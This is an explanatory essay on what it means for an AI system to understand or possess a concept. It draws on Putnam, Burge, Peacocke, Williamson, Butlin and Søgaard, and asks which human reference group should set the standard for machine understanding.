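# Standards for whether an AI system understands a concept

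## What does it mean to ask whether a machine understands a concept?

When most people say that a machine understands a concept, they are judging it by what they would expect another person to know. A doctor who hears that a chatbot "understands" rashes will expect it to tell a rash from a burn and to ask sensible follow-up questions, because that is roughly what she would expect of a junior colleague. People seldom write these expectations down, and different people expect different things. A dermatologist, a parent and a five-year-old can all use the word "rash", but a machine that does as well as the five-year-old may fall far short of the dermatologist.

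Scientists asked this question about other minds long before they asked it about machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, notes that researchers have devised clever tests for animals, infants, people whose cognition develops atypically and patients with brain injuries. It also claims, without offering data, that current AI models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If this is right, a test that works well on people may work badly on machines. Much of the dispute over machine understanding is about that possibility.

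### Concepts, contents and conceptions

Philosophers do not agree on what concepts are. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) lists mental representations, platonic entities, patterns of behaviour and linguistic expressions as candidates. Most questions about machines do not require an answer to this. In the neutral sense, a concept is whatever a thinker uses to think about a kind, property or relation. Philosophers often write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words and things. RASH is what someone uses to think about rashes, "rash" is an English word, and a rash is a patch of irritated skin. HAIKU and FAIRNESS are concepts in the same sense.

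The content of a concept is what it refers to, while a thinker's conception is all the beliefs, examples and associations that thinker connects with the concept. For example, a scholar may have spent a career on Leibniz, while a layperson knows only that he was a German philosopher. Their conceptions of Leibniz hardly overlap, but the layperson still understands the scholar when she says that Leibniz died in Hanover, because they are both thinking about the same man.

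Two concepts can have the same content, so sharing a content is not quite the same as sharing a concept. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, takes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Every square is a regular diamond and vice versa, but someone can know what it takes for a shape to be square without knowing what it takes for it to be a regular diamond. This fine distinction makes little practical difference for most everyday words.

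A medical chatbot has no skin and has never itched, so whatever conception it has of rashes must be very unlike a patient's. Because content is distinct from conception, this difference alone does not show that the two cannot share the concept, any more than a layperson's ignorance about Leibniz shows that he cannot think about Leibniz. Anyone who denies that the chatbot has the concept must explain why this difference in conception matters when so many differences between people do not.

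### Having a concept and mastering it

Possessing a concept means being able to think with it. Verdejo treats this as all-or-nothing. A person possesses the concept RASH only if they can think of rashes as rashes. The philosopher Gareth Evans added a further condition in 1982, which he called the generality constraint. A creature that can think "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" must also be able to think "my skin is green" and "this plant is red". A program that could produce only one fixed sentence about rashes would fail that condition, even if the sentence were true.

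Mastery of a concept is a matter of degree. Someone has mastered a concept when they can explain it, recognise instances of it and apply it correctly across a wide range of cases. The vocabulary in this literature is inconsistent. Verdejo uses "understanding", "grasp" and "mastery" for the same thing, and notes that several other philosophers call it "conception". Full mastery would be complete knowledge of the concept's content. Verdejo thinks the measure of completeness probably shifts with context, and he quotes the philosopher Wayne Davis, who is confident only that it must be "something short of omniscience".

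People often possess a concept without mastering it. Greenberg (2007) reports in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Tyler Burge has convinced most other philosophers that a person can have thoughts involving a concept without fully grasping it, partly because people are willing to let those who know better correct them. If that is right, possessing a concept is a low standard, and a machine that meets it has not done anything very impressive.

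People usually want to know whether a machine meets a higher standard than that. Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, describe a level between mere possession and full mastery, which they call reasonable mastery. On their view, a child who has memorised that one and one equals two possesses the concept PLUS but does not understand addition. A five-year-old who believes that three times three is nine only because someone told her so merely possesses MULTIPLICATION. A nine-year-old with an ordinary education understands it, though most nine-year-olds lack full mastery.

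For some concepts, this middle level requires practical ability. Bengson and Moffett imagine a woman, Irina, who is awake and sober but tries to add one and one on a blackboard and writes down 1, then 0, then 11. Nobody who watched this would credit her with reasonable mastery of PLUS, and they conclude that reasonable mastery of an arithmetical or logical concept requires the ability to use it in simple ways. By contrast, a skater can know how to do a quintuple salchow, a jump with five full turns in the air, without being able to land one. It seems to follow that a machine with no body could understand SALCHOW quite well, but a machine that cannot add would lack reasonable mastery of PLUS.

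### Which system, and understanding of what?

*Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T. Every claim about understanding then has the form "S understands T". Most loose claims about machine understanding leave S, T or both vague.

Someone who asks whether "AI" understands logic problems might mean a whole class of systems, such as language models in general, which Chen and colleagues call a base system. They might mean one particular model after its training has finished (a trained system), or that model with a search engine or a person coaching it through the steps (an embedded system). Or they might mean the model and its human coach as a single unit (a distributed system), in which case the understanding need not belong to either of them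 alone. The answer can differ from one of these systems to another. The same is true of people, since a graduate may understand first-order logic with pencil and paper but flounder without them. Commercial products add a further complication, because a product that looks like a single model may pass each query to one of several models.

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, give a good example of why the boundary matters. Bob cannot explain or identify safe driving, but he follows the prompts of his car's safety system and has an excellent driving record. Bob plus the car might understand safe driving even if Bob alone does not. Zhang and colleagues think that treating the two as one subject hides useful information about how Bob's understanding depends on this particular aid.

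The target of understanding must be specified just as carefully. "Language" could mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system might do well on one and badly on the other. Saying that someone understands something also nearly always implies that they have some ability or background knowledge beyond knowing a fact, and which ability or knowledge counts depends on the target. Zhang and colleagues point out that "Bob knows his phone number" is an ordinary sentence, while "Bob understands his phone number" sounds odd until we imagine something extra that Bob can do, such as dial it from abroad.

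### Four kinds of criterion

Even when S and T are fixed, people can disagree about what "understands" requires. Chen and colleagues sort the candidate criteria into four kinds. Two of them, internal models and abilities, can each serve as a complete account of understanding. The other two, causal history and experience, are requirements that someone may add to either account.

On a model-based account, whether a system understands something depends on its internal representations and algorithms. Freeborn (2026) defends such an account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On this view, a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet these conditions but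 generally fall short of the scientific ideal. One problem with model-based accounts is that researchers must decide which internal properties matter and then find them, which they can so far do only under limited conditions. Another is that a system might have an internal model but not use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

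An ability-based account avoids the problem of the idle model by treating understanding as nothing more than performance. Its best-known precursor is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use. Others concluded from this that a person understands "bottle" when she can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Philosophers disagree about which performances count. Some choose answering "what if things had been different?" questions, while others choose solving problems or recognising instances. In each case, it is difficult to infer a general ability that covers untried cases from the few performances anyone has observed.

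An image classifier that labels a picture "class 949" illustrates the requirement about causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. To find out what the system has understood, if anything, one can ask what the human labellers meant by that class and look at the photographs its developers used to train it, which showed strawberries. In another example, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who feels that the therapist understands only the Alex it has met is relying on history, because neither the system's internal state nor its behaviour distinguishes the two.

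Another possible requirement for understanding is experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, she means that the girl has not experienced love, even if she knows the word. Chen and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, but they treat the requirement cautiously because there is no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience. They also suggest that experience might be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Perhaps only someone who has loved can build the right internal model of love, but the understanding consists of the model.

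### Two systems that predict falling distances

To see how the criteria pull apart, Chen and colleagues invent two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observations: so far after one second, so far after two, and so on. It finds the entry and returns it. EQUATION has no table. It computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres, and for three seconds 44.1. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than a table of real drops for the times in that table. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

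Two imaginary scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark ranks LOOK-UP higher because she holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode ranks EQUATION higher because its formula captures something about how the distances arise, which is at best implicit in the table. They agree on every number, so running the same test again would not settle their disagreement.

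A different test might distinguish EQUATION from LOOK-UP. If asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer if its table contains only whole seconds. If half the questions had been like this, LOOK-UP could not have scored above 50%, so its 83% depended partly on which questions were chosen. Someone who holds an ability-based account of understanding therefore need not agree with Dr Benchmark. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, EQUATION's performance alone shows that it is better, without anyone inspecting its internal workings.

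EQUATION should not get too much credit either, because its prediction for a feather dropped in a room will be badly wrong. The program may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. This vagueness is in T, and further tests can narrow it down. Causal history also complicates the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries came from actual measurements, it has a direct link to real falling objects, including the effects of air resistance, though what it understands on that basis would be narrow and certainly not gravity. The requirement about experience does not clearly settle how to judge the two programs.

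Philosophers have been uneasy about systems like LOOK-UP for decades. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who understands no Chinese sits in a room and follows a book of instructions for replying in Chinese to the Chinese messages he receives. Searle claims that the person will seem to understand Chinese but does not, though philosophers still disagree about what the case shows. Ned Block, also a philosopher, made a related point with a machine that relies on a series of look-up tables and so might mimic intelligence while lacking understanding.

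Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether the score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. A positive blood test, for instance, can be excellent evidence of an infection, but it is not the infection itself. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmark performance could constitute understanding only on an ability-based account; on a model-based account, it is at most an indirect sign of what is going on inside the system. Even people who favour the ability-based account mostly treat scores as evidence in practice. A researcher who gives a model a few hundred reasoning puzzles wants to draw conclusions about its reasoning in general rather than its performance on those particular puzzles.

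This matters because good evidence can become unreliable. When developers optimise a system for a particular test, we can learn less about anything else from its score on that test. This is known as Goodhart's law. Evidence that is sound for people may also be unsound for machines. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could score in the top 10% on the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. A law student with such a score usually also has relevant experience and an ability to handle new cases, which are what a licensing body cares about. The exam cannot establish whether a machine with the same score has them too.

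### What a human standard has to settle

Whether LOOK-UP's score of 83% is good by human standards depends on which people it is compared with. Physicists with calculators would presumably do better, and most passers-by would do much worse. So a human-relative standard has to name a reference group, the people whose knowledge or performance the machine has to match. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who complains that researchers often compare machines with an idealised human, a habit he calls "anthropofabulation".

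After choosing a reference group, we still have to decide how well the machine must do relative to it. The threshold could be the performance of the group's average member, its best member, or the weakest member whom we would still credit with understanding. Zhang and colleagues warn that pessimists about language models can set the threshold so high that some humans would not meet it. Among Bengson and Moffett's schoolchildren, requiring full mastery of MULTIPLICATION would exclude most nine-year-olds, whereas requiring mere possession of the concept would admit a five-year-old who has picked up one line of the times table.

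Someone also has to decide what evidence counts, and Zhang and colleagues build this decision into their definition of understanding. On their account, a verifier (whoever is judging) picks out all the inputs relevant to the target, and the subject's understanding is the full set of those inputs paired with the outputs it produces from them. The definition sets no passing threshold, and it makes the verdict depend on how good the verifier is. A person who cannot tell French from English might watch the language model Claude handle French and conclude that it understands English. Similarly, most people would consider the taste of apple juice relevant to whether someone understands apples, but a verifier who asks only written questions will never find out whether the subject knows that taste.

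These choices affect one another. A hospital might require its chatbot to match dermatologists on RASH, which sounds demanding, and then test it with a multiple-choice exam. Dermatologists who do well on such an exam have also spent years looking at skin, so their scores are good evidence that they can recognize rashes by sight, which the exam barely tests. Someone would have to check that skill separately for the chatbot.

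## How much must a person know to have a concept?

For many words, a person can know very little and still have the concept. Hilary Putnam (1975) wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that he knew each only as a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong if he had called a beech an elm.

### Elms, gold and the division of linguistic labour

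Nothing in Putnam's head explains why his word "elm" covers elms and not beeches. To illustrate this, he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that people there swap the two words. A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam lives there, with the same images and sentences running through his mind, but he means beech when he says "elm". Since the two men are the same on the inside, the difference in what they mean must come from something outside them.

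Putnam argued that the knowledge needed to use a word like "gold" lies largely with other speakers. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but only those few need to know the test, because the others can ask them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. Other words, such as "chair", involve no such division. Putnam suggested that every language community has at least some words like "gold", a hypothesis he left for sociolinguists to investigate.

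If he was right, a person's concept can have a definite content that the person cannot pick out. It is hard to see how the minimum knowledge required could be much lower. But Putnam did not think a speaker could rely on other people's knowledge alone.

### Why a speaker has to know that tigers are striped

Putnam set two conditions for having acquired a word. The speaker's place in the world and in the community must give the word its usual reference, and the speaker must use it well enough that people do not say things like "he doesn't know what a tiger is". Someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects can meet the first condition, because his word refers to tigers if it does so in his community. He can even say true things, such as "tigers take up space". But he might also point at a snowball and ask whether it is a tiger, and Putnam thought there would not be much point in talking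 to him about tigers.

To count as knowing a word like "tiger", a speaker needs what Putnam called a stereotype, a conventional idea of what a normal member of the kind is like. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes. The speaker has to know only that the stereotypical tiger is striped, not that every tiger is, because an albino tiger is still a tiger, and tigers would still be tigers if they all lost their stripes.

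Communities expect speakers to know more for some words than for others. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they need not be able to tell elms from beeches. For "molybdenum", it may be enough to know that it is a metal. Putnam also imagined a community that expects everyone to recognise an elm and would say that anyone who cannot does not know the word. His own knowledge of trees would meet the English standard but not theirs. He compared these minimum standards to a driving test, but allowed that someone could meet them in part, for instance by knowing that tigers are large cats without knowing that they have stripes.

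This is already the kind of human standard that people apply to machines, and it comes from ordinary expectations rather than expertise. But Putnam did not say how to find out what a community expects. His examples rest on his own sense of what English speakers would say, and only a survey could show whether they really do require someone to know that tigers have stripes.

### Arthritis in the thigh

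Putnam's elm speaker is merely ignorant, but *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) considers a man who is wrong about a definition. The man has many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which he could have learned from any dictionary. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

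Burge then asks us to imagine the same man with the same physical history in a different community. He has the same aches, hears the same words and takes the same complaint to his doctor. The only difference is that doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople in this community apply "arthritis" to a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In this second situation, the man's community does not use the word "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it. He therefore cannot believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. His beliefs are about the wider group of ailments, and what he tells his doctor may well be true. So his thoughts differ between the two situations, although his body, experiences and dispositions are the same in both. Burge concludes that the difference comes from the people around him.

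Philosophers call this view social externalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines it as the position that the contents of our beliefs and intentions depend essentially on the norms of our social environment.

The man's reaction to the doctor counts against the objection that he had a private concept from the start, one covering both joints and thighs, and attached the wrong word to it. If he had meant something of his own by "arthritis", he could have replied that his thigh trouble was the sort of thing he had in mind. Instead he treats the doctor as knowing more than he does about the disease he was worried about. This is deference, a readiness to correct one's use of a word to match the usage of experts or of the community.

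McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that Burge's example shows that the content of all beliefs depends on the social environment, or that it extends Putnam's result to every general term. Burge's patient is also rational, speaks good English and knows a fair amount about his illness. So even if Burge is right, the case shows that someone can have a concept while getting part of its definition wrong, not that he could have it while getting nearly everything wrong. Some social externalists would go further and say that even a man who thinks sofas are religious artefacts has the concept SOFA. Others think that two people can stop sharing a concept once their conceptions differ enough.

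### What it takes to have AND

Christopher Peacocke, in his 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*, set a stricter condition. He held that there is nothing more to a concept than what a correct account of grasping it would tell us. To define a concept, on this approach, a philosopher states the condition that a thinker must meet to possess it, which Peacocke called its possession condition. His example is conjunction, the concept that English speakers express with "and". Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the condition as three forms of inference:

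- p, q; therefore p and q
- p and q; therefore p
- p and q; therefore q

A thinker has AND only if she finds inferences of these forms "primitively compelling", and finds them so because of their form. This means that they compel her without her having worked them out from some other principle, and that she need not think their correctness depends on anything else. For example, someone who hears that it is cold and wet can conclude that it is wet without consulting a rule.

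The three forms also determine how "and" contributes to the truth of a sentence. The first guarantees that "p and q" is true whenever p and q are both true, and the last two guarantee that p and q are both true whenever "p and q" is true. Only the standard truth table for "and" satisfies all three. "Or" doesn't fit all three forms, because "there is tea" doesn't follow from "there is tea or coffee."

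Someone who fails this condition cannot make up for it by deferring to others. A man who accepts every correction to his use of "and" but cannot see that "cold and wet" implies "wet" does not have the concept.

Ludwig points out that conjunction is one of the most favourable cases for Peacocke, because the truth table gives the full meaning of "and". Nobody has anything comparable for RASH. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* ("Possessing a concept according to Peacocke", 2001) objects that Peacocke's account is circular and conflicts with the requirement that different people be able to share a concept. It also rejects his distinction between inferences that belong to a concept and inferences that depend on factual beliefs. Burge's patient shows why this distinction is hard to draw. Most people would call "arthritis affects only joints" part of the definition, but the patient learns it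 from his doctor as he might learn any other medical fact.

Peacocke and Burge may conflict less than they seem to. Peacocke words his principle in terms of a thinker "who has mastered the concept", and nobody thinks that Burge's patient has mastered ARTHRITIS. If possession conditions describe mastery, the patient can fail them and still think about arthritis.

### Recombining thoughts

Evans's generality constraint concerns the form of a person's thinking and not its accuracy. In general terms:

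A thinker who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F".

With three objects and four properties, that makes twelve thoughts, including some the thinker will never have reason to think. The constraint applies only where the object and property make sense together, so a thinker doesn't have to be able to think that the number seven is damp. Ludwig reports that Peacocke tried to derive this constraint from his own account of concepts.

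The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that a creature could satisfy the constraint weakly or strongly. An animal that can register that a fruit is green and a bug is blue might also be able to register that a fruit is blue, but only when a blue fruit is in front of it. A person can wonder whether there are any blue fruits even when none are in sight.

Burge's patient passes even the stronger version. He can think about arthritis in his wrists, his ankles and his father. His false belief is also evidence that he can recombine his concepts freely, because he formed it by combining ARTHRITIS with THIGH.

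### Could a competent speaker reject the inference?

Peacocke's conditions assume that anyone who has the concept must accept certain inferences. Timothy Williamson attacked this assumption in 2007. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls his target the "strict understanding-assent link", the idea that someone understands if and only if they assent to certain sentences that are supposed to be true by meaning alone. A standard example is the claim that nobody can grasp VIXEN without accepting that every vixen is a female fox.

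Williamson replies by describing competent speakers who refuse to accept even the sentence "every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every F is a G" is true only if there are some Fs, and he believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he rejects the sentence. Stephen has a theory of vagueness on which some borderline animals make the sentence neither true nor false, so he does not accept it either. Their views are strange, but it would be odd to respond by teaching them what "vixen" or "every" means. They learned these words the way everyone else did, and they can explain exactly what they disagree with.

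A similar problem arises for AND. Suppose an author thinks each of the hundred claims in her book is 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. She might conclude that she can accept p and accept q without being entitled to accept "p and q". Even if she is wrong, she seems to mean the same thing by "and" as everyone else. Peacocke could answer that she still finds the inference compelling but resists it for theoretical reasons. This answer is hard to judge because, as Ludwig notes, Peacocke's definition covers "primitively" but not what it is to find an inference compelling.

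Jerry Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book, doubts that a person must accept any non-trivial inference to have the concept DOG. Even "dogs are animals" could turn out to be false if dogs proved to be Martian robots, and someone who discovered this would still have the concept. For Fodor, having the concept DOG is being able to think about dogs. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, quotes him saying the same about tables and prime numbers. This account may well be correct, but it is little help in finding out whether a particular person or machine has a concept, because it leaves open what to look for.

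I find Williamson's examples convincing, but both concern people who reject one sentence and are otherwise ordinary speakers. They do not show that someone could reject every inference involving foxes and still have the concept. They are also largely compatible with Putnam's requirement. A man who believes that zookeepers paint the stripes on tigers will deny that tigers are striped, but he still knows the stereotype. A single wrong answer on a test therefore cannot prove that someone lacks a concept, because the answer might come from an odd theory rather than a failure to understand.

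### A chatbot that accepts correction

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used social externalism to ask whether a machine could share our concepts. He concluded that a text-only medical chatbot could have concepts such as RASH, but that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not.

Butlin's argument against GPT-3 rests on the view that a system represents whatever it needs to keep track of to do its job. A medical chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with a patient, so it needs to represent the patient's skin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text, so it needs to represent only words. Butlin knew that GPT-3 could answer 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test without any helpful context, but he thought it could do this by representing which sentences are common, without representing the kings and battles they are about. On his view, later using GPT-3 for other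 jobs doesn't change what it represents, because only the job that shaped a system determines what the system represents.

The argument is weakest in moving from the task a system performs to what that task requires. Keeping track of a patient's condition might be very useful for predicting the next line of their medical notes. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, makes a related point. Language models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they must find another way to guess the missing words, and he thinks this requires a model of the world.

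Butlin describes three ways a chatbot could have a shared concept. One is deference. Suppose a chatbot calls a mark from a felt-tip pen a "tattoo", and the user tells it the word is wrong. If it then changes how it uses "tattoo", it is doing what Burge's patient did.

Another way to acquire a concept is to treat a word as automatically about the same thing each time it comes up. When someone first hears of "prairie style" architecture, she acquires a concept of whatever the phrase refers to, before she knows what the buildings look like. If a chatbot automatically treated its SHINGLES concept and the user's word "shingles" as about the same thing, its concept would inherit the word's content.

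On some theories, a concept is about whatever it reliably tracks. A man who cannot recognise a curlew's call can still keep track of curlews if his friend mentions them whenever she hears one. A chatbot could similarly keep track of headaches by relying on users to report them. This does not settle whether it could have the concept HEADACHE without ever feeling pain, and some philosophers think that concepts of sensation and colour are special.

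On the deference route, it matters whom one defers to. Burge's patient defers to his doctor, but he would presumably not have accepted an absurd claim about arthritis from a stranger. A chatbot that accepted every correction would follow its latest user rather than the experts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, also note that feedback from the world mostly reaches a model as text in its context window, the text it can currently draw on, and changes the model itself only through further training. That a correction may not last may not matter much for whether the model has the concept, since a man with severe amnesia who accepts his doctor's correction and forgets it by morning has still deferred to her.

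### From chatbots to language models

Since 2021, other researchers have argued that a language model does not need to be a chatbot to refer to things. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise one such argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community in which these names have a history of use. A model that learns from the community's writing may gain the ability to refer to things in much the same way.

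Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, about relations between pieces of text (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, about relations between words and things.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Where reference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | – |
| 2 | Yes | No | – |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | The model's internal picture of the world |
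| 4 | Yes | Yes | Chains of communication that link the model to the world |
| 5 | Yes | Chatbots only | Feedback from people |

Searle holds the first position, Mandelkern and Linzen the fourth, and Butlin the fifth. Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both language models and chatbots refer to things, partly because of their internal structure and partly because of their links to the outside world. He suggests that internal structure matters more for colour words and outside links matter more for proper names.

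Søgaard argues against Butlin by imagining a language model that is already so good at conversation that training it as a chatbot changes none of its parameters. Butlin has to say that only the chatbot understands, even though the two versions are identical. If people then copy both versions and share them online, Butlin's view implies that some copies understand and others don't, depending on which version they came from, and Søgaard finds this absurd.

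A social externalist need not be so troubled that two identical models differ, because Burge's argument already implies that two physically identical people can have different thoughts. The models are a more extreme case, since Burge's patient has some concept in both communities, while one of the models is supposed to have none. But Søgaard has another objection that seems to me more damaging. He argues that ordinary language models also satisfy all three of Butlin's conditions. If "experts" includes the people who wrote the training text, for example, then training already adjusts the model's use of words to match theirs.

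Søgaard also worries that the fourth position is too permissive. If a causal link to human text were enough for understanding, a model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would understand language. This is a good objection to the view that causal links are sufficient, but Putnam never held that view. The full-stop model could not use the word "tiger" acceptably, and would do no better than the man with the snowball.

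### The parrot that says "red"

The worry that deference makes concepts too easy to have is older than language models. The philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but Brandom denies that it has the concept RED because it does not grasp what follows from what it says. It does not know that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, or that something red all over is not green.

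The parrot poses a problem for the view that deference alone is enough for having a concept. When it says "red" on seeing an orange, its trainer withholds the seed, and over time it comes to say "red" when other people would. If deference were only adjusting one's use of a word to fit other people's, the parrot would defer just as Burge's patient does.

The patient can do several things that the parrot cannot. He can combine ARTHRITIS with his other concepts, as Evans requires, while the parrot cannot wonder whether its cage used to be red. He also treats the doctor's correction as a reason to change his mind, and concludes from it that something else must be wrong with his thigh. Deference lets him share a concept that he only partly understands, but it works because he already understands a good deal.

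This fits with Williamson's argument. Perhaps there is no particular inference that a person must accept to have RED, but someone who could draw no inferences with it would be in the same position as the parrot. A requirement to draw enough of the usual inferences, without a fixed list, would exclude the parrot and include Peter and Stephen. But it would be vague, and I doubt anyone can say exactly how many inferences are enough.

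A text-only chatbot is in some ways the parrot's opposite. It has never seen anything red, but it can state that scarlet things are red and that red things are not green, so Brandom's complaint about the parrot does not obviously apply to it.

The minimum is still low. Putnam and Burge did not propose it as a measure of how well someone understands a concept, and it would be a poor one. Putnam had the concept ELM but knew too little about elms to survey a city's trees. Having a concept determines what a person's mistakes are about. The doctor can correct Burge's patient because they are both thinking about arthritis. In the same way, if a chatbot has the concept SHINGLES and tells a patient that shingles is always harmless, it has made a mistake about shingles, whereas a parrot that repeated the sentence would not have made any claim about shingles.

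## Which people should set the standard?

Whether a language model does better than people at a task can depend on which people take part. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, collected 174 uses of "they" from Reddit and asked 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models to sort them by whether "they" referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3 with a search tool, got 94.5% right. Online workers who claimed no expertise in English averaged 69.0%. Seven students who had done well in linguistics averaged 80.8%, and one of them got 95.7%, slightly more than the model.

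Whether the model understands "they" as well as people do therefore depends on which people it is compared with. Stokhof thinks this is part of what "understand" means, as it is with "tall". A girl can be tall for a twelve-year-old and short for a basketball player. Similarly, a person can understand calculus well for a high school student and badly for a civil engineer.

### From any human to the expert

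"As well as any human" can mean as well as some human, which is a very easy standard to meet, or as well as every human, which is a very hard one. The table compares five possible reference groups, using RASH as the example.

| Reference group | What a machine would have to show | Which people would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any human who has the concept | It knows that a rash is something on the skin | Nobody who has the concept |
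| The average adult | It reaches the middle score of all adults on a test about rashes | About half of all adults |
| A reasonable member of the community | It knows what others take for granted, such as that rashes often itch and that some need a doctor | Young children, some newcomers and a few adults |
| A well-educated adult | It can also explain how an allergy and an infection can each cause a rash | Many adults with little schooling, and some graduates |
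| An expert | It can tell shingles from eczema by looking | Nearly everyone, including some doctors |

Neither experts nor the least knowledgeable people who have a concept set a good general standard. A system could match the least knowledgeable by knowing as little as Putnam knew about elms, which he could not tell from beeches. An expert standard is too strict, since if only dermatologists understood RASH, most people who have complained of a rash did not understand their own complaint.

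The "average person" whom researchers construct from group data may not resemble any actual participant, as Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. This is one problem with using the average adult as the standard, even if it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each know two of three facts about rashes, and each is missing a different one. The majority is right on every question, so a machine that has to match the majority must know all three facts, although none of the three people does. Something similar happened with Hartmann's pronouns, where the majority vote of 48 annotators was right 86.2% of the time, well above the average for either group of annotators.

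The average can also change. If a health campaign taught everybody about shingles, a machine that had matched the average adult would fall below the new average without having lost any knowledge.

### What one person may expect another to know

The reasonable member of a community is harder to define than the average adult, because the standard depends on what people may expect of each other. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied this kind of expectation in conversation, called the information that two people share, and know they share, their common ground. Some of it is personal and comes from things they have done or seen together, such as last night's dinner. The rest is communal and comes from belonging to the same community.

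Two dermatologists who meet for the first time at a conference have no personal common ground, but each can say "erythema" without explaining that it means redness of the skin. Each has evidence that the other is a dermatologist, assumes that dermatologists know the word, and assumes that the other is reasoning the same way. Either of them would say "redness" to a taxi driver, but could go back to "erythema" if the driver turned out to be a retired nurse. Everyone belongs to many communities, such as a country, a profession or a chess club, so what others may expect of a person depends on who that person is talking to.

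This explains why Putnam's English speakers have to know that tigers are striped, and how the reasonable member differs from the average one. Suppose that 60% of adults know that shingles comes from the chickenpox virus. The average adult knows it, but if a speaker took it for granted, four in ten listeners would not follow. Communal common ground contains only what nearly everyone in the community knows and expects others to know, so for many concepts it will include less than the average adult knows.

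This account is hard to apply to a chatbot, which does not belong to a profession or a town. Its users can judge it only by how it writes. A stranger who uses "erythema" correctly probably has some medical training, but, as with the bar exam, the same inference is unsafe for a chatbot. Marti and colleagues found that people also overestimate how many others share their concepts, so someone who writes a test based on what she thinks everybody knows will probably include things that many people do not know.

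### The tomato and the reasonable person

Courts have long had to choose between ordinary people and experts. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court decided whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because the law taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. Botanists classify the tomato as a fruit, but the court ruled that it was a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words, and people usually eat tomatoes with the main course rather than for dessert.

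More expertise does not always make a better standard. The judges thought that words in a tax on goods should mean what they mean to the people who buy and sell those goods, but they did not think the botanists were wrong about tomatoes. Burge's arthritis patient has a reason to defer to his doctor, because he wants to know about the disease she studies. A greengrocer who sorts food by how people cook it has no such reason to defer to a botanist. A recipe assistant that put tomatoes in every fruit salad might know more botany than its users and still misunderstand what they were asking for.

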